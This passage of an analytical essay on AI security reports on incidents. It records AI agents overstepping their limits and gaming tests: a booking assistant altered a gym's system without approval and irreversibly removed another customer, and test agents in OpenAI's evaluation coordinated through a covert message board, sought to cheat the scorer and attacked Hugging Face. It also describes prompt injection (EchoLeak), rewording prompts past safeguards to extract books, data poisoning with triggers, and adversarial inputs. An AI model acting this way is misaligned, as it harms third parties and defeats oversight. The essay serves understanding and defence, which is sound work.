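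This rule is appealing because nobody has to detect the attack. However, The Record reports that the rule's author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Many of the jobs that companies want agents to do require them to read text from strangers and act on it with the owner's powers, such as reading incoming invoices and paying them, or reading bug reports and changing the code.

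Many practitioners share David C's concern. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranked prompt injection first in its list of LLM risks for the third year running. Recorded incidents alone would not have put it in the top ten. OWASP believes few clean cases reach public databases because security teams work hard to block injection. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had easier ways in.

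### What a model gives away

Models also have weaknesses that don't come from confusing instructions with data. Three of them threaten confidentiality, because a model keeps traces of its training data and its answers reveal its abilities.

In learning to predict its training text, a model stores some passages almost exactly, especially those that occur many times. Someone who supplies the beginning of such a passage may be able to get the rest. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried this on four commercial models from 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more. In their best runs with the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% of the text nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The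 plain request worked on Gemini and Grok. For the other two, the researchers altered the request until a version got past the safeguards, which took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

Those figures can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed from model to model. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. A famous novel is also an extreme case, because copies and quotations of it are all over the web, whereas a customer's complaint about a lamp probably appears once in the retailer's old tickets. Still, the experiment shows that a commercial model can contain a long text almost intact, and that its safeguards may not prevent someone from extracting it.

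Sometimes an attacker only wants to know whether a particular record was in the training data. If a pharmacy trained a model on complaints about one drug, learning that someone's message was among them would reveal that the person had probably taken the drug. This attack, called membership inference, works because models tend to predict text from their training data slightly better than similar text that was not in it. Some sentences are easy for any model to predict, so a careful attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles.

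This attack takes a lot of computation and works only moderately well on language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to test it in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Their score is the chance that the attack rates a random training record above a random outside record, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score stayed below 0.7 for models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters trained in the usual way. For one small model, it rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they halved the training data and used each example twice. A company that trains a model several times on a small set of its own tickets may therefore be taking a larger risk than a developer who trains a general model on most of its text only once.

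An attacker can also copy the model's abilities by sending it many questions, recording the answers and training another model to reproduce them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, and call it distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling the company's Claude models without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

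That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed, so a limit on each account might not have stopped the copying. A patch cannot prevent it either, because the copied answers are what customers pay for. Providers can verify customers' identities and look for accounts that behave alike, much as banks do to detect fraud.

### Inputs that mislead a classifier

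Integrity can fail when someone designs an input to produce the wrong label. Suppose the retailer adds an image classifier that approves a refund if a customer's photo shows a damaged product. A fraudster wants the classifier to label an intact lamp as broken.

A simplified classifier shows how this is possible. It multiplies every number in the image by a weight, adds up the results, and reports damage if the total is above zero. A small photo of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains about 150,000 numbers. The fraudster changes each number slightly, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, so every change raises the total. If the change is ε and the average size of a weight is m, the total rises by 150,000 × ε × m. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.004 is about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. With an average weight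 of 0.01, this change raises the total by 6, although nobody would notice a difference in the photo.

Random noise of the same strength would typically move the total by only about 0.02, because most of the changes cancel out. A classifier can therefore do very well in tests with blurred or grainy photos and still fail against an attacker who calculates the changes. Real image classifiers have many layers and do more than add, but over very small changes they often behave enough like this one for the same method to work.

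The calculation requires the weights of the target model or a similar one. Attackers can often get a similar model's weights, as with the Android apps built from shared public files. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that crafted inputs can cause misclassification in critical security contexts. Malware detectors are an obvious target because malware writers can keep altering a file until the detector passes it.

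### Poisoned training data

Attackers can also act long before anyone uses the model. Developers train LLMs on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish a page. An attacker can publish pages designed to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor.

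Researchers used to express the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data, for example 0.1%. This was reassuring, because larger models train on more text and an attacker would have to plant proportionally more of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the phrase.

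One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. At the older figure of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. The team found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. The pattern also held when they poisoned the later training that adapts a finished model, where a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference.

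Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The team also did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic thinks that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because attackers must settle on their documents before defenders inspect the data and the model. This helps the developer more than a retailer who downloads a finished model and never sees what went into it. The study still gives reason to doubt that a large volume of clean text will dilute an attack.

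Poisoning the documents that a model consults while it runs is easier to undo than poisoning its training data. If somebody plants a false returns policy in the retailer's help pages, staff can delete the page and the assistant will stop retrieving it. But once a model has been trained on a document, deleting that document from the training data does not change the model.

### Inputs that exhaust a system

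The computation needed to answer an ordinary web request varies fairly little. For an LLM, it depends much more on the request, because it grows with the length of the prompt and the answer and, for an agent, with the number of steps it takes. An attacker can exploit this with a sponge attack. For example, a short email might ask the mailbox assistant to check a complaint against every order the customer has placed, then check the result again in several other ways.

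Suppose an ordinary email takes three calls to the model and the attacker's takes 300. One hundred such emails then cost as much as ten thousand ordinary ones, and a limit on the number of incoming emails would be unlikely to stop them. The retailer needs to limit the calls, tokens and money that each email can use. These limits will cut off some honest customers with complicated problems, since nobody can say in advance how many steps a case requires. An overall spending limit also gives the attacker a new target, because using up the budget early would keep other customers' emails from being processed for the rest of the day.

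OWASP calls this problem unbounded consumption and moved it from tenth to sixth place in its 2026 list because of the resources and costs needed to tackle it, according to Coker. The gibberish backdoor is also an attack on availability. Anthropic points out that someone could put a trigger phrase on web pages to make a model unusable whenever it retrieves them. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, the trigger increased the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 200 at the end of training. An increase of 50 already made the text noticeably worse.

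Sponge attacks are probably the weakest evidence for this view. The model may always be open to wasteful requests, but ordinary code can count the model's calls and stop it without having to process the meaning of the email.

### Why retraining differs from a patch

To fix an SQL injection flaw, a developer replaces the faulty line with a parameterised query, checks that the rest of the program still works, and sends the new version to everyone who uses it. A model has no such line to replace, because its response to a fraudulent email comes from billions of parameters, most of which also contribute to its responses to legitimate ones. Developers usually collect examples of the attack and train the model to resist them. This changes its behaviour on those examples and similar ones, but nobody can say exactly how far the improvement extends.

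Ye and colleagues conclude that models have learned to recognise familiar attacks without learning to identify the source of the text they read. They hid a conventional injection in a web page and asked agents to summarise the page. Most of the models followed the injection in at most 2% of attempts, and one did so in 26%. When the researchers added text that imitated the style of the models' own written reasoning, success rates rose to between 56% and 70% for every model. In a related test with chat assistants, rewording the same forged reasoning in a different style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

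They describe the result as "whack-a-mole" and point out that a model trained to treat requests to upload files as suspect will also treat some of its own user's requests that way. Each round of training can therefore make the model less useful while leaving it vulnerable to the next variation of the attack.

The book experiments offer a rough test of how quickly companies can respond. Ahmed and colleagues told the four developers about their method in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing, a common practice with software flaws. The method still worked on some of the systems after that. This is only weak evidence that the flaw is hard to fix, because the companies may have had more urgent work. One of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was by then no longer available in its developer's chat application. Withdrawing a model is a complete remedy, while further training is slower and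 less certain. When Souly and colleagues continued to train poisoned models on clean text, the language-switching backdoor faded gradually, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

Retraining still helps. A model that obeys 2% of injections is much safer than one that obeys 26%, and ordinary software also has flaws that are hard to remove. But a defender can promise less after retraining a model than after adding a parameterised query, which protects its slot against every possible input. The 2% rate was measured only on the inputs that somebody tried, and an attacker can try others.

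### How much risk remains

The NCSC also co-signed the joint guidance that places AI security within ordinary cybersecurity, which is consistent with its warnings about models. In an earlier article, it warned that prompt injection and data poisoning can be extremely difficult to detect and mitigate, and recommended designing the whole system securely, since "no model exists in isolation". David C matches his recommendations to the ETSI standard, which defines AI security as a subset of cybersecurity. The centre's later advice on agents is to start small, apply existing security practices from the outset and plan for failure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

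People who hold this view therefore recommend much the same controls as people who see AI security as ordinary cybersecurity. The two groups disagree about whether the residual risk, which remains once those controls are in place, is sometimes large enough to rule out a use altogether. David C writes that an LLM may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot safely bear that risk. A sceptic could answer that every system carries some residual risk, including a mailbox staffed by people, and that managers accept such risks every day.

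That answer is convincing for capped refunds, but less so for disclosures that nobody can reverse. On this reasoning, the retailer could let the assistant look up the sender's own orders and issue small refunds, but should not let it search every customer's correspondence while it answers strangers. Managers may find that hard to accept, since an assistant that can consult every past case would probably give better answers. David C fears that companies will deploy such systems first and think about injection later, as they did with SQL databases, and that a similar wave of breaches may follow.

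## The view that staff practices and workflows change most

Specialists who hold a third view of AI security think that most harm starts with employees' choices about using AI tools or with the way managers rearrange work around an AI component, and that the model itself is seldom the cause. For example, an employee might paste a customer's complaint into a public chatbot and ask for a polite reply. AI tools often come into use this way, without anyone at the company deciding to deploy them.

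In *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, RK (2026) writes, "The model is rarely the weak point. The workflow is." On this argument, a company could switch to a better model and keep most of its problems, such as keys that give far more access than a task requires, missing logs, and payments made without an approval step. RK partly blames the division of labour. Companies tend to give questions about AI security to data scientists, who can evaluate a model but may not control access to other systems. Security engineers often hear about an agent only after it has gone live.

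This suggests asking whether an incident would still have happened if the model had been flawless. For some of the attacks on RK's own list, the answer is no. The list includes prompt injection through emails and shared documents, and a model that reliably separated instructions from data would defeat most of those attacks. Most of the other cases that support this view meet the test more fully.

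This view predates chatbots. In *Cybersecurity Management of AI/ML Applications*, Shukla, Wrenn and Pearlson (2020) counted the people who design, use, manage and secure an AI system as part of its attack surface. Their two examples, a medical diagnosis system and a self-driving car, are products an organisation buys deliberately. A chatbot needs only a browser, so employees can now start using one without involving the purchasing or security department.

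### What employees paste into chatbots

Shadow AI is staff use of AI tools their organisation has not approved or does not monitor. Some of the most widely quoted figures on it come from the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study by the American telecoms company Verizon. Police forces, forensic firms, insurers and others contributed cases from November 2024 to October 2025. The study covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR* (2026). Some of its AI findings come instead from the records of data loss prevention software, which inspects data leaving company devices and flags anything that breaks a policy.

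Verizon counts 45% of employees as regular users of AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier. Of the people who used AI services on those devices, 67% used non-corporate accounts. Users submitted source code more often than any other type of data.

The 45% is the share of employees who frequently use AI tools, including those who use a chatbot that their employer pays for. Verizon's full report uses the words "authorized or not", as quoted by Data Privacy and Security Insider, a law firm's blog. Many accounts treat the figure as the share of employees who break the rules, partly because of Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). The summary at the top of the release gives 45% as the figure for "unapproved" AI, but the release later gives it as the figure for frequent use of AI tools in general.

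The 67% figure comes closer to measuring shadow AI, because employers can see little of what happens in private accounts even if they allow the tool. If the share is the same among regular users, about 30% of all employees regularly use AI on company devices through an account their employer does not control. The press release leaves out both the 67% and the finding about source code.

Verizon's clearest evidence of rule-breaking comes from data loss records and does not include the percentage of employees involved. Shadow AI was the third most common non-malicious insider action in those records, and its share had grown fourfold in a year. LayerX, a security vendor, counted 858,440 events involving generative AI tools. These events show that data left the company, not that anyone misused it. The records also don't cover what employees do on their own phones.

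Security staff still worry because an employee of the retailer might paste forty customer complaints into a chatbot through a private account and ask for a summary. Even if the summary is excellent, the provider now has the complaints on its servers, saved in the employee's chat history. The provider's terms with the employee determine how long it keeps the text and whether it may train a model on it. The retailer cannot require a second login step on that account, delete the complaints or check who has read them. If the employee resigns, they keep the chat history. Anyone who steals the employee's password can read the complaints without accessing the retailer's systems.

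Browser extensions can leak data even when employees paste nothing. As Munera's *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) explains, extensions that track what a user is browsing collect internal content as employees move through company sites. At the average company in Verizon's data, more than 15% of users had installed unauthorised AI extensions.

### Why bans push use out of sight

*The Shadow AI Catch-22*, an article from the risk-management company DNV, warns that employees hide their AI use when their organisation offers no controlled way to benefit from it. If the retailer bans public chatbots and blocks them on its laptops, an employee can still photograph the screen with a phone and upload the picture. The retailer then loses the data and has no record that it left.

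Surveys confirm that many employees ignore the rules. PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) covers 1,250 office workers outside IT in Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, all at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Among those who had used AI for work, 66% had used a tool they believed company policy barred. Half of all respondents had done work tasks with AI on a personal device, 44% had used AI to get around the limits of approved tools, and 34% had put customer data into public AI tools. PagerDuty commissioned the survey and sells software to IT departments, so the exact percentages are best read with some caution.

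The evidence that bans cause the secrecy is weaker. About 30% of the AI users in PagerDuty's survey named restrictive policies as a reason to hide their use, but a third named scrutiny from managers, which can happen without a ban. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports an academic survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries. It found that 57% of employees hid their use of AI and presented its output as their own work, while only 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. If both figures describe the same employees, at least 17% hid their use without knowing of any policy, and some of them may have wanted credit for the work.

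Many employees also don't know their employer's AI rules. Fortune (2026) reports a survey by WalkMe, a software company, in which 78% of executives wanted to discipline staff for shadow AI. Only 21% of workers had ever received a warning about AI policy, and 34% did not know which tools their employer had approved.

None of these surveys compares similar companies with and without a ban, so the claim that bans backfire rests mostly on reasoning. That reasoning is fairly strong, because employers can't control what employees do on their personal phones. Munera recommends that companies assume employees are using public AI tools, offer an approved tool that is just as convenient, and extend data loss monitoring to AI services. Convenience matters because many employees told PagerDuty that they work around the tools they already have.

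### How a purchasing agent accumulates power

Companies can also create weaknesses when they adopt AI officially. In a hypothetical example from joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, the owner of an AI purchasing agent gives it broad access to financial systems, email and stored contracts to avoid delays, and checks those permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to accept its output without checking it.

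An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses gains all of this access. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert, and the logs look normal.

The agencies present this as a privilege problem, but each stage also matches a step in a well-run purchasing department's workflow.

| What went wrong | Workflow step that failed | What the agencies recommend |
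|---|---|---|
| The agent kept broad access that nobody checked after launch | Access review | Regular audits of changes in identity and privileges |
| One agent wrote to vendors, changed contracts and approved payments | Separation of duties | Separate roles for coordinating, reading and acting |
| A minor outside tool became a way in | Supplier vetting | Checks on where each component comes from, and a register of trusted ones |
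| Other agents relied on the output, and nobody had to question a normal-looking log | Ownership | A policy that states who owns the risk and who answers for errors |

Separation of duties is the easiest of these to lose by accident. In many companies, the person who negotiates with a supplier cannot also approve its invoices, so fraud requires two people. Someone automating purchasing may see both jobs as one process and give them to one AI agent, without deciding to remove the safeguard.

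Splitting the work between two agents restores only part of the lost protection. If both run on the same model, a forged invoice that deceives one may well deceive the other. The agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents when the stakes are moderate and adding a human approver when they are high. However, human reviewers can tire or lose the skill to judge what they approve.

Even an agent that starts with narrow access tends to gain more. Suppose the retailer first lets the mailbox assistant read orders. In March the retailer lets it issue refunds, in June it lets it change addresses, and before Christmas it adds a temporary link to the warehouse that nobody removes. Each addition makes sense, but no manager approved the combination, which might let someone with one persuasive email have a parcel sent to a new address and get a refund for it as well.

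This gradual growth is called permission creep, and it also happens to employees who keep their old access when they change jobs. A job change at least gives the personnel department a reason to check an employee's access. Agents have no job changes or resignations to prompt a check, so somebody has to schedule one. The six agencies also want organisations to forbid agents from changing their own privileges, and to set an expiry date on any authority one agent passes to another.

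### Permissions granted at sign-in

An employee can give an AI tool access to company data without sharing a password. Many tools let people sign in with a Google account through a system called OAuth. Google shows the employee the permissions the tool requests, such as reading email or opening files. If the employee agrees, Google gives the tool tokens, which are strings of characters that let it use those permissions. Agarwal (2026), in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You*, explains that the tool stores the tokens on its own servers. The tool can therefore keep reading the email after the employee closes the browser, and anyone who steals the tokens can read it too.

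An attacker did this to Vercel, a company that hosts websites and web applications, in an intrusion that became public in April 2026. At least one Vercel employee had used a work account to sign up for an AI office tool made by Context.ai and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to data-stealing malware that infected Context.ai in about February. The attacker obtained tokens there and appears to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026).

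According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to reach the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into the company's systems. Once inside, the attacker decrypted environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they run. Vercel says these variables were non-sensitive.

One ordinary safeguard that did not apply was the extra login step many companies require, such as a code from a phone. The head of one AI security company told SecurityBrief UK that the attacker did not need to bypass it, because the token was valid and allowed exactly this access.

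The other was supplier vetting. Companies usually vet a supplier before signing a contract, but Vercel was not a Context.ai customer and had no contract with it. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* therefore blames a "definition gap" rather than a procurement gap. If a purchasing department counts only the companies it pays as suppliers, it will miss the free tools that employees connect.

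Context.ai says that Vercel's configuration appears to have let an employee grant such broad permissions. A stricter setting might therefore have made a difference, while even a flawless model at Context.ai would not have. Administrators can require approval for new connections and remove old ones that nobody uses. Both measures are standard access control, and specialists who see AI security as ordinary cybersecurity would recommend them too.

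### Agents that security teams do not know about

An agent that an employee builds on a laptop may leave less of a record than a connected application, which leaves a permission grant that an administrator can look up. If the agent signs in as the employee, the logs show the employee opening files and sending messages, perhaps at an unusual speed. Some agents also create other agents to handle parts of a task, which adds to the number of unlisted agents.

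The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend a register of approved agents. Staff should regularly compare the register with the agents that are running, and systems should refuse any agent or key that is not listed. This works for agents that have their own keys but is less effective against an agent that uses an employee's login, because that login is legitimate.

Nobody seems to know how many such agents there are. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) includes agents that operate outside existing guardrails among its top five risks, but this security vendor's ranking doesn't show how common they are. Many companies would struggle to count them, since 68% of the organisations in IBM's 2026 breach study had no governance to manage AI or detect shadow AI, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*.

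### When a familiar voice counts as proof of identity

AI can also weaken a workflow at a company that doesn't use it. Many payment procedures depend on one employee recognising another, and AI can now imitate a person's voice or face.

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected fraud at first, but then joined a video call with what appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues. They were deepfakes, imitations that the fraudsters had made with AI. The employee then sent the fraudsters about HK$200 million (US$25 million) in 15 transfers. Hong Kong police described the case that February, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

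The employee sought confirmation, as fraud training recommends, but got it on a call that the fraudsters had arranged. A safer procedure requires the employee to hang up and ring the finance chief on a number from the staff directory, or a second person to approve the payment separately. Neither rule depends on anyone spotting a fake, so both should keep working as the fakes improve.

More recent evidence shows that attackers often target such procedures by phone. Munera describes callers who persuade a company's help desk to reset the second login step on someone else's account. In Verizon's 2026 data, attackers got in through pretexting (winning a person's trust with an invented story) in 6% of breaches. In simulated attacks, the median click rate was 40% higher for voice and text messages than for email. These figures include impostors using their own voices, so they don't show how often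 attackers clone someone else's. A help desk that resets accounts for any convincing caller is vulnerable to impostors whether or not they use a cloned voice.

### Whether this is an old failure under a new name

A sceptic could say that almost everything here is familiar bad governance. Employees brought their own software to work long before chatbots, and DNV acknowledges that organisations have struggled with this "shadow IT" for decades. Arcade, which sells security products for agents, blames the Vercel breach on a "decades-old pattern" in which an outside application stores powerful, long-lived tokens and becomes a target. It says the breach involved neither prompt injection nor a bug in an LLM. In 2025, attackers similarly stole tokens from Drift, a sales application, and used them to take customer data from Salesforce. Google, Zscaler and Cisco were among the companies affected.

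Verizon's report partly supports the sceptic. In a passage that Munera quotes, it describes AI's main effect as "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". That conclusion is based on 793 people whom Anthropic had caught misusing its Claude models. It is good evidence about attackers on one company's platform, but it does not cover employees who paste source code into a chatbot.

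People who hold the third view can accept that the failures are old and reply that AI changes their scale and speed. Regular AI use on company devices tripled in a single year, faster than most company policies could adapt. The growth in leaks may be mostly due to more people using AI, though. Shadow AI's share of the data loss records grew fourfold while the share of employees who regularly use AI grew threefold, so the average user may not have become much more careless. The comparison is rough, because one figure is a share of events and the other a share of employees.

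Speed matters more for agents because, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn, they can work faster than people can monitor them. They also warn that greater autonomy increases the impact of design flaws and incomplete oversight. For example, a purchasing clerk with too much access who handles 20 invoices a day would process about 5,000 between two annual access reviews. An agent with the same access that handles 2,000 a day, weekends included, would process 730,000.

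The sceptic is right that both cases need an access review, but a yearly review is much less useful for the agent. The company would need software that checks the agent's authority at each payment and cancels permissions the agent no longer uses. It would also need a named person to decide what happens when the software refuses a payment.

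## Which weaknesses do real incidents exploit?

A company that can afford only some of these safeguards needs to know how attackers get in. If AI security is ordinary cybersecurity, investigators should mostly find stolen keys, misconfigured servers and missing permission checks. People who worry about learned models would expect more injected instructions and poisoned data, and those who blame staff practices would expect unapproved tools and unreviewed access.

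IBM's annual study of breached organisations gives numbers on which weaknesses incidents exploit, but few details. For a handful of incidents, the companies involved or outside investigators have published enough to follow events from start to finish.

### IBM's study of 602 breaches

IBM (2026) covers 602 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the interviews, and IBM sponsored the study and analysed the results. The average breach cost $4.99 million, while malicious breaches in which the attackers used AI cost an average of $6 million. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) instead gives $6 million as the average for all breaches.

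Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the full report, states that 21% of the organisations in the study (about 126) reported a breach that targeted an AI model or application, up from 13% a year earlier. Of these, 92% lacked proper access controls for their AI, such as permissions tied to a person's role or a second login step. According to IBM, the two most common causes were a badly configured cloud service and a compromised application, plug-in or API (an interface through which programs exchange requests). Each accounted for 27%, or about 34 organisations. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*, gives "about one in five" for these causes, but that figure seems to be the share of all organisations in the study that had an AI-related breach.

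IBM sees the result as evidence for something close to the ordinary-cybersecurity view. In *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), Limor Kessem, who leads IBM's cyber crisis management, traces many of the breaches to "structural weaknesses in the enterprise environment" rather than flaws in a particular model.

Familiar failures were the most frequent, but two attacks on models were the most expensive. Model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, cost $6.07 million on average, and prompt injection cost $5.89 million. Badly configured cloud services came next at $5.25 million. Compromised connections to other software cost $4.37 million, less than the average for all breaches. No type accounted for more than about 34 organisations, so a few very costly breaches could have determined this order.

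The study also found that the figure for security incidents involving shadow AI had risen from 20% to 43% in a year. Cybersecurity Dive treats the 43% as a share of security incidents. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), however, the 20% is the share of breached organisations that said they had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI. Another 69% said they had not, and 11% were unsure. If IBM asked the same question in 2026, the 43% is also a share of breached organisations.

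This does not mean that shadow AI caused 43% of the breaches. Emerging Europe reports that 49% of the shadow AI incidents led to lost or compromised data, which would be roughly 21% of the organisations. IBM (2025) itself blurred the distinction by describing the previous year's 20% as breaches "due to" shadow AI.

### Why the figures do not show causes

The 92% figure does not show that access controls would have prevented most of the AI-related breaches, though a rough comparison appears to strengthen that case. Only 40% of the 602 organisations applied access controls to AI models and data. If the two percentages measure the same thing, about 10 of the 241 organisations with controls had an AI-related breach (4%), compared with about 116 of the 361 without them (32%).

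They may well measure different things, because an organisation can have some controls and still lack "proper" ones. The people IBM's researchers interviewed were also describing their controls after a breach, when they were likely to judge them inadequate. A company that rushes to deploy many assistants gives attackers more targets and probably has less time to set up permissions, so haste could explain both the missing controls and the breach.

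Every organisation in the sample had suffered some kind of breach, so the sample excludes companies whose access controls kept all intruders out. IBM also states in its 2025 methodology that the sample was not scientific, so margins of error do not apply, and that it probably favoured organisations with mature security programmes. Each year's study uses different organisations, so the rise from 20% to 43% does not measure change within any particular company.

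The cost figures raise similar doubts. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, but company size may explain some of that, because a large company has more employees who might use an unapproved chatbot and more customer records to lose. Organisations that made extensive use of AI and automation in their security work paid $1.93 million less per breach than those that used none, but Emerging Europe points out that the study does not adjust for how good their security was in other ways.

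IBM has a commercial interest in that comparison, since it sells security automation and the identity and encryption products that the findings favour. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), the study's web page, presents advice on securing agents' identities alongside the headline numbers, and Kessem's article ends with links to IBM's data security products. The numbers may still be right, and some are unfavourable to IBM. The 2025 edition associated the adoption of AI tools, which IBM also sells, with breach costs about $194,000 above average. Still, the counts of what organisations reported deserve more trust than the savings IBM associates with particular controls.

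Most organisations that knew of an attack on their AI also lacked basic protections, as the ordinary-cybersecurity view predicts. The 92% figure is best read as descriptive, because the study cannot show how many of those attacks the protections would have stopped.

### Stolen tokens at Drift and Vercel

Drift, the sales application whose tokens attackers stole in 2025, is a chat assistant that companies put on their websites. It answers visitors' questions and passes likely buyers to the sales team. To do this, it needs access to the customer records that those companies keep in Salesforce. Salesloft, which owns Drift, held the tokens that gave Drift this access.

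Salesloft and Google both published accounts of the theft. The attackers got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where developers store code, between March and June 2025. They then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. For at least ten days in August, they used the tokens to copy records from clients' Salesforce accounts, and they searched the records for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

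The attackers did not have to deceive the assistant, because the tokens would have worked just as well if Drift had been a contact form without an AI model. The AI component mattered only because hundreds of companies connected their customer records to the same supplier to use it, which made that supplier well worth attacking.

The intrusion at Vercel eight months later also depended on stolen tokens, but in that case an employee had connected Context.ai's tool, and nothing prompted a supplier review. Drift's clients had adopted the product at company level, so such a review could have considered it, although a questionnaire is unlikely to have revealed an intruder in Salesloft's code. Both thefts fit the ordinary-cybersecurity view, and Vercel's is also good evidence for the view that staff practices matter most.

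### An email that Copilot obeyed

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, depended on the model obeying a stranger's text. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, chats and files. In 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security showed that an outsider could extract private information from it by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything.

The email contained instructions that Microsoft's prompt injection filter did not block. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email along with internal documents and put them all in the prompt. The model followed the instructions and wrote some of the internal information into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser automatically requested that address, as browsers do to display pictures, which sent the information out of the company.

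This would not have happened if the model had used the email only as information, or if the program had asked before contacting outside addresses. Contacting them automatically is a much older weakness than Copilot, and many email programs block pictures from strangers for a similar reason. Microsoft had also restricted contact with outside addresses, but the researchers found a way around that.

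Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers before Aim Security published its findings in June 2025, and said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak therefore only partly supports the warnings about learned models. A widely used assistant with several layers of protection failed as they predict, but the only known attackers were researchers.

### A gym booking at someone else's expense

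In August 2026, an AI assistant in Australia caused harm without any attacker. Asked by a user to book gym classes, the assistant altered the gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) adds that the assistant could not reverse the removal. After ABC News reported the case, the Australian Signals Directorate issued a reminder to use agents carefully.

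The directorate links the incident to specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. This AI-specific weakness harmed the integrity of the booking records. It may also have made the class unavailable to the customer who lost a place in the queue.

But the booking system accepted the changes. If it had checked on its own servers whether this customer was allowed to make them, it would presumably have rejected them. A customer with some technical skill could probably have done the same by hand, though most would never think to try, and some would feel bad about pushing a stranger off the list. The flaw may have been there for years without anyone using it.

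The assistant also appears to have belonged to the user rather than the gym. A business can therefore face a new kind of website visitor without adding any AI components itself. The directorate's advice to such businesses is mostly conventional: to scan software for vulnerabilities and authenticate its users.

### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a highly capable internal research model could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI says in its technical report that it ran the tests in an isolated environment, with certain safeguards off so that the results would reflect the models' true abilities. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, had no part in the tests, but hundreds of the AI agents being tested attacked it.

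*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, reconstructs much of what happened. A fault in the benchmark made some agents' tasks impossible. These agents began looking for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in shared software, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and roughly 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face.

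The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the answers they needed, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

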